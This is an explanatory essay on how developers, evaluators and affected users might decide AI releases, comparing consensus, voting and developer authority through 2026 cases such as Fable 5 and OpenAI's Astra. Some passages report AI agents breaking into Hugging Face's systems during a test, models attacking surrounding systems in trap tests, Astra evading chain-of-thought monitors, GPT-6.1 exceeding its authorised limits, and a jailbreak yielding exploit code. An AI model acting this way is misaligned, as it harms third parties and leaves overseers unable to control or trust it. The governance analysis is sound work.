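# How developers, evaluators and affected users decide together on releasing AI systems: consensus, voting and deference to authority

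## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

A release decision settles whether, when and in what form an artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes available to people outside the company or group that built it, usually called the developer. The developer releases a model, which is the trained program at the core of an AI product, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Deployment is a broader term for putting a system to use, including use inside the developer's own company, which outsiders may never hear about.

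In 2019 OpenAI set off a debate by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its new model Claude Fable 5 from all customers three days after launch, following a US government order whose reasons it disputed.

Disagreements about releasing an AI system involve the developer, the evaluators who test the system or audit the developer's safety claims, and the affected users, meaning everyone who will use the system or bear its effects, whether or not they are customers. A decision rule is any procedure that turns their separate judgements into one decision, and different rules can produce different decisions from the same judgements.

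### The options, and which of them can be undone

Solaiman arranged the options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Her examples stop at 2022, but the scale still fits. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model to itself. Its staff may use the model every day, so it may already be deployed even though no outsider has access, and the developer can end this internal use at any time. A little further along, a few chosen testers or partners get access. For example, in July 2026 only a limited number of vetted US organisations in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

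The next step is access for anyone who signs up, often for a fee, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. As long as the weights stay on those servers, the developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and cut customers off.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can take the file off its own website, but the copies remain, and their holders can strip out the safety controls. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, warned that the harms of an open-weight model can be irrevocable. The experts also wrote, tentatively, that they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have.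 Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Delay keeps every other option open, but the developer loses time against its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that his company would put off the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

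A developer can withdraw a hosted model and later restore it. The government's letter about Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and by the next day the company had shut off access worldwide. On July 1 it restored access worldwide, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*. Withdrawing a model stops further harm but does not undo past harm, so the shutdown could not change what users had already done with Fable 5 in its first three days.

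### What each group knows and wants

The developer knows the most about the model itself, because its staff chose the training data, ran the internal tests and can inspect the weights. It also loses sales and ground to rivals every week it delays release. Bateman and colleagues observed that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, largely by privately weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms. The party that knows the model best therefore usually has the most money at stake, and outsiders have trouble telling whether its confident claims of safety come from that knowledge or from financial interest.

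Evaluators know what happens when somebody tries to make the model misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and a test can cover only the uses that somebody thought of. An evaluator who passes a model that later does serious damage will lose reputation, which is a reason for caution, but a firm that hopes the developer will hire it again has a reason to be lenient.

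Affected users know from experience where the system's errors harm them, where its refusals get in the way, and what it has made cheaper or possible. Much of this knowledge comes too late for the first decision because, as Solaiman points out, some effects may not be detectable before deployment. She adds that the people whom AI systems affect most rarely work at large technology companies, so their experience does not inform the decision unless somebody asks them about it. Users do not always want more caution. Anthropic wrote that many of its users had complained that the safeguards on Fable 5 were too broad. Affected users also have different interests. A programmer may want a more capable assistant, while a hospital patient's records might be stolen by an attacker using that same assistant.

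### Disputes of fact, of forecast and of value

Two people who disagree about a release may be disagreeing about different things, and the Fable 5 affair shows how easily these are confused.

One factual question in the dispute was what the model could do once somebody got around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to do this, known as a jailbreak. The Tech Portal reported that the jailbroken model identified certain software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Giving each model the same task and comparing the results can settle a question like this, but the public has had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own comparison because the government's letter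 gave no specifics.

Another part was a forecast of whether the safeguards would hold. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, but Anthropic thought it likely that people would eventually find one. It was relying on jailbreaks staying narrow or expensive and on its monitoring catching attackers quickly. During the suspension it added a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, and claimed that this blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases. That figure is for a known attack, and no test before release can fully confirm a prediction of how the classifier will perform against people who study it and adapt.

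The rest of the dispute was about values, namely how much risk is acceptable and for whom. Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new deployments. Someone could accept every technical finding in Anthropic's statement and still think a small added chance of a serious cyberattack is unacceptable. More testing would not resolve that disagreement. Bateman and colleagues argue more generally that release decisions rest on imperfect information and so depend on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk, which is a value judgement.

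The choice of decision rule depends partly on the kind of question. On a question of fact, it makes sense to follow whoever ran the best tests. On a forecast, people's records of past predictions deserve considerable weight, and the combined guess of many informed people may too. On a question of value, technical skill gives no one special standing, and the people who will bear the risk have a strong claim to be heard.

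A value judgement can be part of what looks like a measurement. Bateman and colleagues recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was an argument of this type. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose it is an open problem. If each developer compares its new model with a rival's latest one, every increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

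### Nine people and one model

Suppose a body of nine has to decide whether to sell access to a model through an API next month. Three members work for the developer, three are evaluators and three represent users. This is a multi-stakeholder body, meaning a committee or process in which at least two of these groups take part. The six members from the developer and the users favor release. The three evaluators oppose it because they expect the safeguards to fail.

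| Decision rule | What release needs | Outcome at 6 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All nine votes | Hold |
| Simple majority | More than half, so five votes | Release |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Six votes | Release, with none to spare |
| Consensus | General agreement, with no sustained opposition on an important point | Depends on whether the evaluators press their objection |
| Deference to one member | That member's approval | Hold if the member is an evaluator, otherwise release |

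Unanimity gives each member a veto. A supermajority is any required share of the votes above one half, and the exact wording of the rule can decide the outcome. This rule requires at least two thirds of the votes. If it required more than two thirds, release would need seven votes, and the model would not be released.

A group can reach consensus without being unanimous, although people often confuse the two. Consensus depends on whether the dissenters maintain their objection, not on how many there are. Suppose a body is split 6 to 3 in favor of releasing a model, with the evaluators in the minority. If the evaluators would have liked another month of testing but will not block the release, the body has a consensus and releases the model. If they maintain that the safeguards are inadequate, there is no consensus.

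Deference means acting on another party's judgement instead of one's own. When the body defers to one of its evaluators, six people who favour release set their own opinion aside. They may have good reason to if the disagreement is about whether the safeguards work and the evaluator knows more about safeguards than they do, but they have much less reason if everyone agrees on how likely the safeguards are to fail and disagrees about whether that risk is acceptable.

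The way the chair frames the motion also greatly affects the outcome. Requiring more than a simple majority favours whatever happens when a motion fails, which here is a hold on the release. If the model had already been on sale and the motion had been to withdraw it, the same three evaluators would have needed three more votes under the two-thirds rule and six more under unanimity, and the model would have stayed on the market despite their objection. How much trust a 6 to 3 vote deserves also depends on who voted which way. If the evaluators and users' representatives had voted for release and the developer's own staff against, the count would be the same, but most people would want to know what had alarmed the staff.

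Under any rule, the body can make a wrongful release, putting out a system it should have held back, or a wrongful hold, keeping back a system it should have released. In this case, simple majority has produced a wrongful release if the safeguards do fail badly, and unanimity has produced a wrongful hold if they would have worked. For any given set of votes, requiring more votes for release can only turn releases into holds, so a stricter rule makes wrongful releases less likely and wrongful holds more likely.

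The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. A wrongful release tends to show up through the damage it causes, whereas a wrongful hold leaves little evidence, because nobody sees what the model would have done. How much each error matters also depends on the type of release, since a body can shut off API access a week after wrongly approving it but cannot recall open weights.

The body's verdict is binding if the developer or agency may not overrule it, and advisory if they may. Suppose the nine vote 6 to 3 against release, with only the developer's staff in favour. If the verdict is advisory, the company can still release the model. If a developer chooses to follow all the advice it gets, an observer cannot tell an advisory committee from a binding one until the company strongly wants to do something the committee has advised against. Because the developer holds the weights,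 a binding verdict has to be backed by something such as a law, a contract or the company's own charter.

### Who can block a frontier release in December 2026

In the United States, the developer is still the only party whose approval the law requires before the release of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary early access by the government and disclaims any mandatory licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Yet ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline, as a US official confirmed (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small preview at the government's request. The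 Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In mid-October the government had still not published its voluntary framework, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Evaluators and affected users have no comparable power. State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Proposals to change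 the law include a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) and a bill drafted by Anthropic under which only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and only through a federal judge (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Developers are also planning an industry standards authority modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). In late November the congressional proposals for suspending dangerous systems had not yet become law, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam (*United States*).

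## The view that the developer should decide after taking advice

US law leaves the release of a frontier model to its developer. Some people want to keep this arrangement, provided the developer takes good advice first. Evaluators report their findings, outside experts may comment, and then someone at the company decides and is accountable for the result.

### The case for a single decider

The developer's staff know things about a model that nobody else can learn without their help. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups study its models from inside the company. It promised them some of its own researchers' resources, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved at different stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A committee without such access has to judge a model largely from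 what the developer chooses to report.

Still, the developer can miss things that happen on its own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

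The developer can also act within hours. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A body of nine people from different organisations could hardly convene in that time.

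But these were decisions to stop something, and speed matters much less for a decision to release. Four weeks passed between that August night and Astra's launch on September 3, which is long enough for an outside body to meet several times. A developer could keep the power to shut a model down immediately while someone else decides whether to release it.

The third argument is that a single decision-maker is easier to hold accountable, because a court or a board knows whom to question if the release goes badly. When nine people vote, each can blame the majority, and a chief executive who follows the vote can blame all nine. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its safety policy for its most capable models, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

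Meta has taken this view further than its competitors. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. In the outlet's paraphrase, Meta argues that no private or public body should govern AI oversight and that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia likewise called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, disagrees and has proposed a standards body backed by the US government. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that Meta signed the voluntary White House accord a few days after the ETV Bharat report, so it has accepted some outside auditing.

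Meta's position is most convincing when the people at risk are a company's own customers, who can complain, sue or leave. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. If several developers can each release a similar dangerous model, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### How OpenAI decides

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold the companies accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI's framework sets out in detail who does what before a release.

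Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group then judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

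If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well each protection worked in tests, and how much risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes, such as a narrower release.

The leadership makes the decision, and it can do so without hearing from the group, since under the framework the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the leadership's decision or order a different one, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. When OpenAI gave the committee its present role in 2024, the committee gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, left the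 committee, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported.

Formally, the staff committee recommends, the CEO decides and the board can overrule. No outsider votes at any stage. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, likewise states only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It does commit the company not to deploy a model without further protections if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI also judges what is acceptable.

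The advisers depend heavily on the person they advise. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. A group divided five to four could therefore send up a single recommendation. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the 2025 framework did not identify the members. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, so if the CEO overruled the group, staff could find out while the public might not.

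### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists a further update on May 26. Under version 3.0, the company publishes Risk Reports, where it assesses the risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead with development and deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can decide to proceed and still declare in a Risk Report that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high.

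When a decision rests partly on marginal risk, the policy requires both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve it. Anthropic created the Trust with five members who had backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, tried to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, and planned for them to elect a majority of its board. The trustees do not represent users or the public, but their approval is closer to an outside veto than anything in OpenAI's procedure.

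Marginal risk is a sensible place for an extra check, because a developer under commercial pressure will want to believe the argument that "our rivals are doing it anyway". That argument can justify almost any release if enough rivals are careless. Under OpenAI's rules, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admits publicly what it is doing and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's leadership makes that judgement itself, subject to the board, while Anthropic needs the agreement of people who are supposed to have no money at stake.

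Day-to-day responsibility for safety is separate from this approval. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Staff can take concerns to such an officer, but the officer still works for the developer.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led trial, it built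 an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

The company responded by limiting who could use these abilities. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme, and everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards. In tests with known types of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

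OpenAI also published some evidence against the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. The release relied partly on this monitoring. OpenAI answered that the finding came mostly from tests in which staff had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

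A cautious evaluator and an impatient customer could draw opposite conclusions from these figures. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its own framework. It had also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but they had no vote on the release.

The framework assigns the decision to OpenAI's CEO or the CEO's delegate, but the company's posts say only that "we" decided. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow Astra down. This weakens the accountability argument. A single decider cannot shift blame to a committee, but the public has nobody in particular to question if the company doesn't name that person. The same article reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team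 in July and handed the work to specialists in different teams, an account OpenAI disputes. If the account is right, no single team had the whole picture when the company made its decision, although the argument from superior knowledge assumes that somebody did.

Astra also raised the question of who interprets the rules. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused much of the work on Astra, continued some under stricter controls, and promised to revise the framework. On September 1, when it declared Astra Critical and safe enough to release, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. One can defend this, because in August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule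 Critical out, and by September it had described the protections it thought such a model needed. But OpenAI was deciding what its own promise to halt required while it also wanted to release Astra.

### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra and the suspension of Fable 5

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, having planned to release it in October. In internal tests, according to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI again did not say who made the decision, but wrote that the Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations and that the board's committee oversees them.

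This is probably the best evidence in favour of leaving the decision to developers. OpenAI's own staff found the fault, and the company gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for respecting limits, and the fault was in that same behaviour, so anyone who wanted an excuse to launch could have pointed to the good results of a few weeks earlier. However, the public cannot tell whether the hold was necessary, because the evidence came from the company's internal tests.

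In the June suspension of Claude Fable 5, by contrast, the US government overrode the developer's decision to release the model. The known evidence was the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported, and outsiders cannot say how much other evidence the officials had.

The affair also bears on the argument from speed. Anthropic cut off access within about a day, even though somebody else had made the decision. It could do this because it hosted the model on its own servers, and it could have done the same if an evaluator or a committee had given the order. The developer has to be ready to act quickly under any decision rule, but it doesn't follow that the developer should decide.

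### A review board whose advice the public can see

In May 2022 Liang, Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues proposed a review board for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Their proposal, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, would expose release decisions to outside judgement but leave the final word with the developer. They did not expect developers to agree on a single release policy, but they objected to each one setting its policy alone, because one careless release could harm everybody and because developers would keep rediscovering the same dangers at their own expense.

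The board would have dealt only with researchers' access to models, code and data, not with product launches. The process would start when a developer announced which models were available and what it most wanted researchers to study. A researcher would then submit a two- or three-page proposal stating the purpose, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling the risks. The chairs would assign it to at least three reviewers, including the developer. The reviewers could question the researcher and negotiate over the access, for example by offering API access to a researcher who had asked for the weights. The chairs would summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal, but the developer would make the final decision.

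If the developer departed from the recommendation, the wider community could see it. This is the main difference from OpenAI's procedure, where the advice can stay inside the company. Suppose two outside reviewers think a researcher should not get a model's weights and the developer hands them over anyway. The proposal does not prevent this, but the community would know that the developer had acted against advice, and if the weights leaked, the developer could not claim that nobody had warned it. Liang and colleagues also expected the discussion to change some developers' minds by bringing out facts they had missed.

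The board's members were to come from universities, industry and civil society. Liang and colleagues thought a board dominated by developers would neither earn nor deserve public trust, but one without developers might lose touch with reality and get little done. They hoped general norms would emerge from many small decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose.

The board seems to have remained a proposal, and OpenAI's frameworks of 2025 and 2026 include nothing like it. It would also need changes before it could handle a product launch. A refused research proposal can be revised and resubmitted, and an approved one affects few people, so the board could learn from its mistakes without doing much harm. A commercial launch reaches millions of people at once. The developer may also have far more at stake than a research partnership, and publicity is less of a deterrent to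 ignoring the board's advice when doing so is worth billions of dollars.

### The objection that the decider profits from release

The main objection to this view is that it gives the decision to the party that earns money from releasing the system. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet.

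The objection applies even if everyone is honest. The tests do not establish whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is good enough when other protections are in place. Competition gives a chief executive a reason to lean towards deciding that it is, and the chief executive also appoints the advisers who might disagree.

The companies reply that they have slowed down when safety required it, despite the cost. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The company wrote that the new security measures had been very costly and had delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety,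 as saying that staff whose work did not meet the new requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Developers also have a commercial reason for caution, since a disaster would drive away customers and bring more lawsuits.

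OpenAI's other answer is to let outsiders examine its work. In November it admitted four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors could make it much harder for the company to ignore or hide bad news.

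These replies deserve some weight. The delays were real, and the hold on GPT-6.1 is difficult to explain if the company always puts profit first. But the summer's pauses came after an attack on another company had become public, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a problem that only its own staff knew about. The outside assessors can inform a release decision and criticise it afterwards, but the company still makes the decision.

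Better information also resolves only part of the objection. Even a developer with perfect test results and no financial interest would be making a value judgment about how much risk other people should bear.

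## The view that the parties should decide by consensus

If a developer should not decide alone how much risk other people bear, a rule could require it to get the agreement of the evaluators and users before releasing a system. Supporters of consensus want the group to keep working on a proposal until it has answered every important objection. They do not expect everyone to like the same decision best.

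### Why a group should answer objections instead of outvoting them

Suppose the three evaluators on a nine-member body have found a way around a model's safeguards. The other six can approve the release by majority vote without mentioning the flaw, but if the body decides by consensus, those six have to show that the method no longer works, change the release, or explain why the remaining risk is worth taking.

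Engineers have made the most detailed argument for deciding by consensus. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, does not take formal votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes a group in which 100 people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, the group has no consensus, no matter how many people say the protocol is ready. This rule protects a minority that knows something the majority has overlooked.

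Consensus also makes packing a meeting less useful. In another of Resnick's examples, a man loses an argument about an algorithm and gets a hundred people to post messages supporting him, most of them from his own company and some from its sales and marketing department. The chair asks them whether they have any new information. They don't, so the chair can set their messages aside. A large AI developer could mobilise far more staff and customers than that, and a small testing organisation could not match it.

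Supporters also expect the parties to comply with what they have accepted, which is important when no law or contract makes the committee's verdict binding. A company that helped write the conditions for a release has less reason to look for a way around them than one that lost a vote. Resnick adds that when a group abandons agreement for a majority vote, its members become entrenched in their positions sooner the next time. That matters here because the same developer and evaluators may have to meet again about the next model within months.

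The evidence for these benefits is mostly the IETF's own experience. Resnick does not compare groups that used different rules, and he complains that many IETF groups have drifted into something close to voting. The IETF's participants also largely want the same thing, a network that works, whereas a developer and a hospital patient may have less in common.

### How standards bodies define consensus

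The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish technical standards used around the world. Their joint rules for 2026 define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

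Under the ISO/IEC rules, three evaluators cannot prevent consensus simply by refusing to drop their objection. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition, which is not a right of veto. If it does count, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, and the objectors can appeal.

Under what the IETF calls rough consensus, Resnick explains, a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. If an engineer complains that a design is clumsy, the others may agree and still keep it because they have years of experience with similar code. They have considered the complaint and decided that fixing the fault would take too much work. If they had ignored it, they would not have consensus, even if the engineer had stopped complaining.

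Standards bodies that seek consensus also count votes. At ISO/IEC, a committee chair who doubts whether there is consensus on a revised draft may accept a two-thirds majority instead. National standards organisations then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, treats a vote as part of the evidence of consensus. In its example of a suitable test, a majority of the members must vote and two-thirds of those voting must approve. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making* sets a 75% threshold for votes in that industry consortium.

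These tests give different results for a body that splits 6 to 3 in favour of release.

| Test | Result at 6 to 3 |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC ballot | Fails, because a third of the votes are against |
| ANSI's example | Passes with exactly two-thirds |
| The Open Group's vote | Fails, because 67% is less than 75% |
| IETF rough consensus | Depends on whether the group has answered the objection |

ISO/IEC also disregard a vote against a draft if it comes without a technical comment. If one of the three evaluators gave no technical reason, the count would become 6 to 2, and the release would pass with exactly a quarter of the votes against it. The requirement makes opponents explain themselves, but it would suit users' representatives poorly, because someone who understands the test results and finds the risk unacceptable may have no technical comment to make.

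### How a chair would test for consensus on a release

Resnick advises chairs to begin by looking for objections. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with a release will hear every reservation. If the chair asks whether anyone cannot live with it, mostly people with serious objections will speak up, and the chair can ask for their reasons. One evaluator might say she wanted a longer test report, and another that his team can get working attack code out of the model in an afternoon. The group can note the complaint about the report and move on, but it has to deal with the attack code.

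At an IETF meeting, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows roughly how opinion is divided without producing a count that people could mistake for a vote. Resnick wants it to start the discussion, not finish it. He warns that the wording and order of the questions can greatly change the result, and that a loud majority can discourage someone from raising an essential concern.

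The six who favour release then have to reply. If they only repeat that they consider the model safe, there is no consensus. They could instead improve the model and have the evaluators retry the attack, or limit the first release to vetted customers. If the evaluators can accept the result, even if they don't like it, the body has reached full consensus.

If the evaluators still object, the chair has to judge whether the group has really considered the problem, whether it has examined what will happen if it leaves the problem unfixed, and whether the release still meets the requirements that the body set beforehand. If so, the chair can declare rough consensus despite the three objections. Resnick suggests that the chair name the objection, summarise the answer to it, and ask whether anyone has a different objection. The evaluators can then say if the chair has misunderstood them, and they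 can still appeal afterwards.

The same 6 to 3 split can therefore end in a release or a hold, depending largely on the chair. If the developer can appoint and dismiss the chair, the process may differ little from the developer deciding after taking advice. A release body would need a chair whom neither side controls, and someone outside the body to hear appeals quickly.

Disputes about values are harder to resolve with this procedure. Suppose all nine members agree that the safeguards have a 2% chance of failing badly within a year, but six consider this acceptable and three do not. Resnick allows a group to accept a known fault if fixing it would be too burdensome, but his engineers are choosing among designs for a network that they all want to work. In a release decision, the developer collects the revenue while other people may suffer the damage. The group could offer the three objectors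 a smaller release or compensation, but if neither is enough, the chair can declare rough consensus only by deciding that the majority's view of the risk should prevail.

### Consensus in AI: three sets of rules and one release

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is probably the largest attempt so far to involve all parties in writing safety rules for AI developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared in a multi-stakeholder process. The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks.

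Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on September 30, 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs because the rules would apply mainly to them.

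The chairs wrote the text. They presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in their own name and asked for comments by November 28. When the second draft came out in December, the Commission reported that the chairs had received 354 written submissions and had also questioned participants through interactive polls. A third draft followed in March 2025. The Commission had expected to publish the final version in April but published it on July 10, about three weeks before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect.

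This process was closer to a very large consultation than to consensus in the IETF's sense. Participants could object, and the chairs could change the text in response, but the published procedure had no step at which participants could approve or block the code. This kept a thousand people from arguing over every sentence, but it also meant that nobody had formally accepted the code until companies decided whether to sign it.

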